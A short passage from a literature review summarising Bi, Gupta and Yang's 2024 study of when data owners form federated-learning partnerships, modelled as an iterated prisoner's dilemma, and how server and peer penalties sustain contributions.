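Bi, Gupta and Yang (2024), in *Understanding Partnership Formation and Repeated Contributions in Federated Learning*, study the earlier stage, when data owners decide whether to form a federation or build models alone. They use an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better in any one round by not contributing, although all do better if everyone contributes. They find that a partnership forms only if the parties are not too forward-looking, whereas patience usually helps cooperation in such games, as it does among the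 16 hospitals. They also find that penalties from the server and the other participants together are enough to keep everyone contributing, but neither is enough alone.
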